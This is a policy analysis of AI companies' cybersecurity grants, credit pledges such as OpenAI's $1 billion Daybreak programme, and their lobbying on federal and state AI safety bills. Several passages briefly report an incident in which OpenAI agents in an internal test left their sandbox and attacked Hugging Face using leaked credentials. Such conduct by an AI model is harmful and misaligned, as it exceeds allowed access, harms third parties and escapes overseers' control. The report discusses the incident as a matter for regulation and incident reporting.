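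OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It also had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could hack, so fear caused by the action against Anthropic does not fully explain why it agreed. But Altman was discussing GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick while Lutnick's department was keeping a competitor's best models off the market, and he could hardly have ignored that.

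Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's use of existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has similarly criticised the lack of consistent rules or limits on state power. Their criticism fits June well, but it is harder to apply to the months since August because outsiders cannot see whether the framework replaced these improvised requests or gave officials another way to make them.

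A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and a right of appeal. Under the present arrangement, a company that refuses a request risks export controls or, if it sells to the Pentagon, a supply chain label like Anthropic's. It could challenge either in court, but Anthropic waited more than five months for its first final ruling on the label. In that time, a new model would lose much of its lead over competitors.

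## Security grants, free credits and donated tools

AI companies also give some defenders free or discounted help. The announced amounts are hard to compare, because $1 million in cash and $1 million in free use of a model cost the company different sums and solve different problems.

| Gift | What it costs the giver | What it is worth to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full amount | The full amount, since it can pay for whatever is missing, including staff |
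| Credits, which pay for use of the giver's AI models | The computing for whatever recipients use | Up to the list price, if somebody has time to act on the output |
| Subsidised products | Lost income from buyers who would have paid full price, plus the cost of serving new users | The saving, if the recipient needed the product |
| Staff time | Salaries, and the other work those people would have done | Often a lot, because many recipients have no experts, but it ends when the staff leave |
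| Free tools | Mostly the cost of building and running them | Depends on whether the recipient can fix what the tool finds |

Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free tool that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of odd inputs to make them crash. By May 2025, it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

### OpenAI's grant programme

OpenAI launched its $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023. The program offered grants in steps of $10,000, as cash, credits or an equivalent. Its suggested projects included automatic patching, sorting incident alerts and building decoy systems to trap attackers. OpenAI chose the recipients itself. It strongly preferred practical tools, ruled out offensive projects and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work.

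By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3%. If those projects used up the original fund, they received an average of about $36,000 each, which might pay for several months of one researcher's time. Their subjects included prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defence. OpenAI said it had gained "critical insights" from them, but it named no projects, amounts or results in its March update. In 2024 it had described several recipients, including a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that was working on defences against prompt injection. Such academic projects usually lead to published papers, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment of the whole programme.

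In February 2026 OpenAI committed another $10 million, all in credits. It now wanted teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients were the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). A notice reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* described the new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models".

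The programme therefore grew tenfold but became less like a research fund. Giving credits to specialists makes sense, because they can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. But credits can't cover a student's salary or the cost of testing another company's model, so they are less useful for independent research than the old grants were.

### Money for open-source software

Open-source maintainers have been fairly clear that they need help handling security reports. In late 2025, developers of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, objected after Google's Big Sleep reported a flaw in their decoder for an old computer game's video format. They argued that a company as rich as Google should send a patch or money with its reports. Earlier that year, the volunteer who maintained libxml2, a library for reading XML files, complained of spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports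 from outsiders. Both projects were short of people's time, and a better scanner would have made the shortage worse by producing more reports to handle.

On 17 March 2026, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft with its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation's security projects. Two of these projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that the money would help maintainers cope with large numbers of AI-generated findings and get fixes to users, which is close to what the maintainers had asked for. The amount is small, though, averaging $2.5 million per company, and the total is less than Google alone paid bug bounty hunters in 2025.

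Google and Microsoft had been funding this work for several years. In 2021 Google promised $100 million to foundations that look after open-source security, as part of a five-year, $10 billion cybersecurity commitment. The two companies started Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million. In November 2024 GitHub announced a $1.25 million fund to give 125 projects $10,000 each and security training.

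OpenAI's main contribution is Patch the Planet, in which experts from Trail of Bits check the models' findings and prepare patches for maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports a $17 million commitment to open-source security in credits and direct support. It lists 65 projects under review, 1,885 findings, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted.

Maintainers had accepted 69% of the patches, or about one for every four findings. By comparison, they had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI counts findings that nobody has validated yet, while Anthropic counts only those it has sent to maintainers. Still, they suggest that sending a tested patch helps more than sending a report. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the $17 million pays for experts, which is probably the most valuable use of the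 money.

### Google's and Microsoft's help for local defenders

In June 2023 Google's charitable arm pledged $20 million for cybersecurity clinics at American universities. Supervised students at these clinics give free security help to local organisations such as schools, hospitals and small utilities. A year later Google added 15 clinics, with about $1 million for each, and raised its total to more than $25 million. A clinic gives a small utility somebody to do the work, though students know less than professionals and soon graduate. Some of them may later take security jobs in the area.

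Microsoft has relied more on its own products and consultants. In 2021 it promised $150 million in technical services to help federal, state and local governments improve their security. The same offer included the free upgrades that agencies later had to pay to keep. In June 2024 it offered small independent rural hospitals up to 75% off its security products, and larger rural hospitals a free year of its advanced security suite. It also offered both groups free training and security assessments. It has supported the non-profit Cyber Readiness Institute's coaching scheme for small water utilities as well.

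A hospital that already uses Microsoft's software can benefit quickly from a discount on the software's security features. But the hospital still pays a quarter of the price with a 75% discount, and it faces a much larger bill after a free year ends.

### The $1 billion pledge

In July 2026, hackers with suspected links to Iran attacked water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 US states. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hackers locked many operators out of their own systems and caused several temporary shutoffs. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access to its models and technical help. According to OpenAI, teams used this help to find flaws, develop patches and confirm the fixes while the water systems kept running.

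On 3 September, the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced a programme a thousand times larger. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders. The priority groups are water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The programme was to start in the United States and extend to partner countries within weeks.

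OpenAI has described the $1 billion in different ways. One passage of the announcement includes training, technical support and partnerships in the total, while another refers only to subsidised access. A banner on the Daybreak page reads "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". The difference matters to a small utility, which may need training more than additional access to a model.

OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the application form does not guarantee eligibility, funding, access or a particular timeline. The form asks applicants whether they need access, funding or both, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, which also noted that OpenAI had published no detailed criteria for judging independent open-source projects.

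OpenAI wants recipients to use the whole amount within six months, by about early March 2027, which works out to roughly $5.5 million a day. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak access when the pledge began, and that many recipients would have to use an average of $500,000 each. Anthropic's offer in June 2026 was much smaller. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reported that it was limited to 100 states and other government bodies.

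OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO's use of Daybreak has reached 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a month. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million a month. OpenAI would need more than 100 organisations using Daybreak as heavily as NATO to reach its target, and a rural water utility will use far less.

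OpenAI has not published how much of its $1 billion pledge defenders have used, although half of the six months has passed. It has published good results from some European users. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Suppliers have released fixes. But OpenAI doesn't say that the pledge paid for this work, and these agencies employ the kind of experts that most intended recipients lack.

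### The pilot with MS-ISAC

OpenAI is testing the programme with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings about attacks and helps state and local bodies respond to them. Its members include schools, public hospitals, police forces and utilities. The pilot lasts six months and combines model access with training and hands-on help.

The Center for Internet Security (2026), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, plans to include organisations of different sizes, regions and levels of experience, and to produce guidance for others. This is sensible, because a method that works for a state's security department may fail in a town with one IT worker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many organisations would take part. OpenAI has reported that utilities from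 40 states came to one of its meetings, but attendance shows only interest.

StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cited a 2024 survey in which 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that many water utilities also need people who understand pumps and treatment plants, because a software patch that looks harmless could interrupt the water supply.

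### A hypothetical example of what $1 billion might cost

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* criticised OpenAI for not giving a list price that outsiders could use to measure the discount. The table shows why this matters, using invented percentages for an imaginary company that promises $1 billion in credits at list price.

| Step | Amount |
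|---|---|
| Credits promised | $1 billion |
| Credits that recipients use, at 40% | $400 million |
| Lost sales, if recipients would have bought a tenth of that use anyway | $40 million |
| Extra computing for the other $360 million of use, at 25 cents per dollar of list price | $90 million |
| Total cost to the company | $130 million |

The gift costs this company 13% of the announced figure. The cost would be higher if the company were short of computing power, because every free request would then displace a paid one. It could be lower in the long run if recipients became paying customers.

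The $600 million in unused credits costs the company almost nothing and doesn't help anyone find or fix flaws. Even used credits may not improve security. For example, a water utility might spend $50,000 of credits on scanning its systems and get a list of 200 suspected flaws. If each takes two hours to check, one employee would need ten weeks of full-time work before fixing anything. If the utility can't spare that employee, it will have the list but be no safer than before.

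A better measure of the pledge would be the number of confirmed flaws recipients have fixed, with a separate figure for small organisations. OpenAI already publishes similar numbers for open-source software.

### What happened to federal support

Companies expanded their help as the US government withdrew some of its own. MS-ISAC had operated for 21 years under an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security that in effect subsidised its services, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year in funding for MS-ISAC and a related centre for elections. CISA let the remaining agreement end on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC moved to paid membership.

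CISA described this as a planned end and promised local governments grants, free tools and expert help instead. The main grant programme dates from 2021, when Congress provided $1 billion over four years. That is the same headline amount as OpenAI's pledge, but governments could spend the grants on staff and equipment as well as software. In 2025, however, the department barred recipients from spending new grants on MS-ISAC membership. CISA also lost about a third of its workforce that year, leaving fewer people to give expert help.

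The grant rule prevented local governments from choosing MS-ISAC, the centre they already knew, although CISA could reasonably argue that they should choose their own services instead of relying on one subsidised centre. A large state can probably replace the services it lost, but a small county that used MS-ISAC because it was free may have no budget for an alternative.

Executive Order 14409, signed eight months after the agreement ended, asks agencies to widen access to defensive AI tools and look for grant money to support their use. The order can redirect existing funds, but only Congress can provide new funding. The White House and Texas have also started Project Watershed 250, a pilot to protect local water utilities.

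### Filling a gap or building a market

The case for the companies' gifts is that local defenders need help now and the government is providing less of it. It would be hard to justify telling the utilities attacked in July to wait for Congress. A utility that uses OpenAI's free credits to fix a serious flaw is safer whatever the company's motives, and the patch keeps working after the credits run out.

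The case against free access is that it is also a way to win customers. A week after the pledge, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, and extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. They pay no licence fee for ChatGPT, normally $15 per user each month, and half price for usage from October 2026 to December 2028. OpenAI also approves every verified government body for the lower Daybreak tier at half price. If OpenAI counts the $1 billion at full price, a $100 credit saves these governments only $50.

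OpenAI had other reasons to be generous in September. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and facing scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Governments have kept buying from OpenAI despite the criticism. In December, weeks after California's attorney general sued the company, the state made a deal with the same discount, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*.

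Dependence is a smaller risk here than it was with Microsoft's free upgrades, because an agency can run another company's model on the same code. The risk grows if an agency builds its daily monitoring around one company's tools and lays off its own staff. Recipients can limit the risk by using the credits first to fix old flaws, and by keeping their findings and test procedures in a form that works with other models.

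The gifts clearly build a market for the companies that give them, but their short duration is a stronger objection. MS-ISAC had federal support for 21 years, so towns could plan around it. OpenAI's credits are meant to last six months, and the company has not said what small utilities will pay afterwards.

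## What the companies ask lawmakers to require

OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on itself and its competitors while it was offering free credits to defenders. It asked for stricter rules as 2026 went on, especially after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an April action plan, proposed no new legal duties for AI developers. OpenAI mostly described its own plans, such as expanding trusted access and tightening its internal security. It asked the government to share intelligence about attackers faster, identify the sectors most in need of help, and lead a hub where AI and cloud companies could exchange warnings in real time. These requests would have placed little burden on OpenAI, and wider trusted access also brings it customers.

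Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) went much further. It proposed a federal law requiring developers to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, protect unreleased weights and report critical incidents. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would become permanent. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

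CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Some deadline is reasonable, because an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a useful model for months, but an administration that disliked testing could then make the testing meaningless by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI also proposed no minimum standard for protecting weights, which weakens that duty.

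The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. OpenAI partly allowed for this by phasing in CAISI's duties. Audits could start sooner, because an auditor does not need a new way to measure danger to check whether a company followed its own framework.

On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned in December. The June blueprint had already proposed enforceable duties, although NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described the September request as a reversal. The specific requirements changed more. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice when a model gets around security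 controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment.

The notice requirement fixes a weakness in the June proposal, which covered only incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so a developer could have argued that the June proposal didn't require reporting it. The September wording clearly covers such an attack. The gates may also be stricter. In June, OpenAI wanted developers to decide whether to release a model, but the gates could stop them from releasing one that fails.

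OpenAI published its third paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on 21 October. In it, OpenAI asks governments to require security from companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users, as well as from developers. There is a good reason for this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials someone had published by accident. But extending the requirement beyond developers also spreads responsibility for a problem that began in OpenAI's own sandbox.

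| OpenAI's proposal | AI developers | Other organisations | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| April action plan | No new legal duties | Extra conditions for users with trusted access | Share intelligence and lead a coordination hub |
| June blueprint | Testing, audits, incident reports and protection of weights | Certification for outside assessors | Fund CAISI, override state laws and stop using unevaluated frontier models |
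| September statement | Also monitoring, notice of circumvented controls and tests before deployment | No similar duties for start-ups and small developers | Pass a law before Congress adjourns |
| October blueprint | Secure the systems they control | The same duty for hosts, deployers and users | Modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions |

Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a limit. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking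 while its perplexity barely changed. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI has started to do some of what it wants the law to require. In November it gave four outside groups access to its internal models and systems. The assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* cover models' behaviour, training and monitoring. None tests whether someone could steal the weights, although the June blueprint made the security of frontier models an early priority for outside assessors.

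### Google's and Microsoft's proposals

Google's 2024 policy paper *Secure, Empower, Advance* focused on helping defenders use AI. Google urged governments to avoid rules that would slow defenders down but that attackers would ignore. In comments to the White House in March 2025, it asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that developers shouldn't be responsible for misuse they cannot see or control. This is fair for a model that people download and run themselves, but much less so for one on Google's servers, where Google can monitor its use.

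Microsoft once asked for more regulation than OpenAI does now. Its 2023 paper *Governing AI* proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them, with security requirements attached. It also called for compulsory "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. A regulator can refuse a licence, but CAISI could not stop a release under OpenAI's June blueprint. By May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was emphasising growth more. He told senators that letting the federal government lead on product safety and reviews before release would help the industry.

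All these proposals are older than the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence of what Google and Microsoft would accept now.

### The August open letter

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other organisations published OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the letter appeared a day after OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack. The letter had 116 signers at launch, according to OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’*, and later more than 150, including major banks and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

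The signers warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. In June, the intelligence services of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had similarly warned that models capable of serious hacking were months away from broad availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The services mostly recommended familiar remedies, such as faster patching and tighter access control.

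The letter's signers asked governments for money, coordination and wider access to defensive AI, but did not ask them to impose any new duty on AI companies. None of the letter's requests is legally binding. Those addressed to every organisation apply to all the signers, and the four AI companies also signed up to a list for frontier developers. But the letter sets no amounts, deadlines or reporting requirements, so a signer could do very little and still not clearly break its word. OpenAI did act on one request a week later, by pledging $1 billion to defenders.

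Constantin overstated the effect of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in arguing that it would make much of what the signers wanted mandatory from 11 September. Only the Act's reporting duties began that day, and reporting an exploited flaw to the authorities is different from fixing it or sharing intelligence with other defenders. The criticism applies better to NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important organisations.

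| Group | Main requests in the letter | Does EU law already require this? |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make security a priority for leaders, fix the worst weaknesses and limit access | Largely, for organisations under NIS2, whose managers must approve and oversee security measures |
| Security companies and technology partners | Test defences continuously, share intelligence and help customers install fixes | Partly: NIS2 covers many security providers, but sharing intelligence is mostly voluntary |
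| Governments | Coordinate, fund essential services and widen access to defensive AI | Partly: countries must maintain incident response teams, but need not buy AI tools for utilities |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide models, money and training, and make agents traceable | Mostly not |

NIS2 applies through national laws, which 21 of the 27 member states had passed when IAPP published *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. European hospitals and utilities therefore already have many of the duties that the signers recommended. But a legal duty doesn't give a small hospital the staff to carry it out, so the request for funding and practical help is still useful there.

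### The lobbying record

OpenAI has changed its position on several important questions, sometimes more than once.

| Question | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Altman proposed licences in 2023, then told senators in May 2025 that requiring approval would be disastrous | Compulsory testing without a power to block in June 2026, then "gates" in September |
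| California's frontier AI laws | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; asked in August 2025 that EU or federal commitments count as compliance with state rules | Asked California in 2026 to strengthen SB 53 |
| Federal override of state laws | In March 2025, wanted relief from state laws alongside a voluntary federal scheme | In June 2026, wanted an override alongside a compulsory federal scheme |
| EU rules | Told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system | Signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 |

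In September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Two of them, on evaluating AI, became law that week. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explained that SB 813 provides for criteria to designate independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. The other two bills concern children's use of chatbots and the screening of gene synthesis orders. None of the four bills requires OpenAI to protect its models better.

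OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group wants a national framework that would override state AI laws. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. OpenAI publicly welcomed the final version of that Act. Brockman's donations are personal, but lawmakers are unlikely to overlook his role at OpenAI.

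Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that these positions are consistent if the aim is to influence who writes the rules. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar laws first and Congress then adopts them nationally. That also explains how OpenAI can support SB 53 now and want Congress to replace it later.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Google was among the companies that raised objections to SB 1047 in 2024.

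In Europe, 56 experts from organisations including Google opposed the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty while the EU was drafting the law, according to EFF, a digital rights group that joined them. They feared that governments would use reports of unpatched flaws for hacking. Their view may not be Google's official position, and independent researchers shared the concern. A badly designed security rule can make people less safe, so opposition to such rules isn't always an attempt to avoid work.

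### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more sponsors from both parties.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and send incident reports to the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that most auditors would check only whether a company followed its framework. For the largest developers, a specially licensed auditor would also judge whether their safety practices were good enough.

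Two of the bill's provisions could improve security more than California's law does. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a critical safety incident to include stolen weights and loss of control, without mentioning death or injury. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. A new under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. If these included a real standard for protecting weights, companies could no longer satisfy the law with vague promises.

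The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a much stronger power than OpenAI wanted to give CAISI. It would let the government stop a dangerous model quickly, but an administration in a dispute with a company might be tempted to misuse it, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests.

The bill grew out of a longer draft from June, which would have required audits every six months. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the draft's audits and data-sharing requirements. The July bill requires annual audits, according to PolicyRisk. OpenAI did not endorse a particular federal bill in its September statement, though the FRONTIER Act contains much of what it wanted.

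The bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and by November Trahan was reworking the provision that would override state laws. It is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A Senate bill is stricter about testing before release. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. This would make thorough testing easier, but the government would hold another copy of the weights that a thief could steal. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse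 at the same time as the FRONTIER Act.

A newer proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks. They could see whether staff ignored an alert, which an auditor who visits once a year might miss.

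### Why companies ask for rules

OpenAI may want these rules because it is worried, because it wants one predictable national law, because the rules would hurt smaller competitors, or for all three reasons.

The danger is real regardless of OpenAI's motives, and there is some evidence that the company's concern is sincere. It paused valuable training in August, and after July it asked lawmakers to impose duties that would have exposed its own failures. But by September it also had legal and commercial reasons to look responsible.

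The wish for one national law explains more of the companies' record. OpenAI has asked for federal law to override state laws since 2025, though its view of what should replace them has changed a great deal. With one national law, a company could prepare one set of reports and audits instead of several, and its security staff would have more time for security. But states could no longer respond when a federal law proved too weak, as California is trying to do after the Hugging Face attack.

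Critics close to the White House say that large AI companies want rules that raise smaller competitors' costs. Stanciuc made a similar point, that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI replies that the rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the bill in much the same way in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. According to the article, which companies the bill covers depends on their spending on AI research.

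This reply is convincing for most start-ups, but less so for companies close behind the leaders. OpenAI wants duties to depend on what a model can do. Because open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, a fixed capability threshold could soon cover much smaller developers. The June blueprint's ban on federal use of unevaluated frontier models could also exclude these developers from government work if CAISI tested the largest companies first. Neither problem proves that OpenAI intends to harm its competitors. Congress could reduce both by paying for small developers' evaluations and raising the threshold as hacking ability spreads.

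The companies seem to be motivated mainly by the wish for a single national law. Concern about safety probably explains some of their stricter requests since July. There is less evidence that they are deliberately trying to hold back small competitors, although the rules could have that effect.

OpenAI's response to Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act will be a useful test of its priorities, because the revision would leave stricter state laws in place. If OpenAI supported it, the company would accept tougher rules without getting the single national law it wants. Lobbying to restore the full override of state laws would suggest that it values predictability more than safety. Its position on free evaluations for small developers would be the best evidence of whether it wants to burden its rivals, since a company trying to do that would have little reason to support free evaluations.
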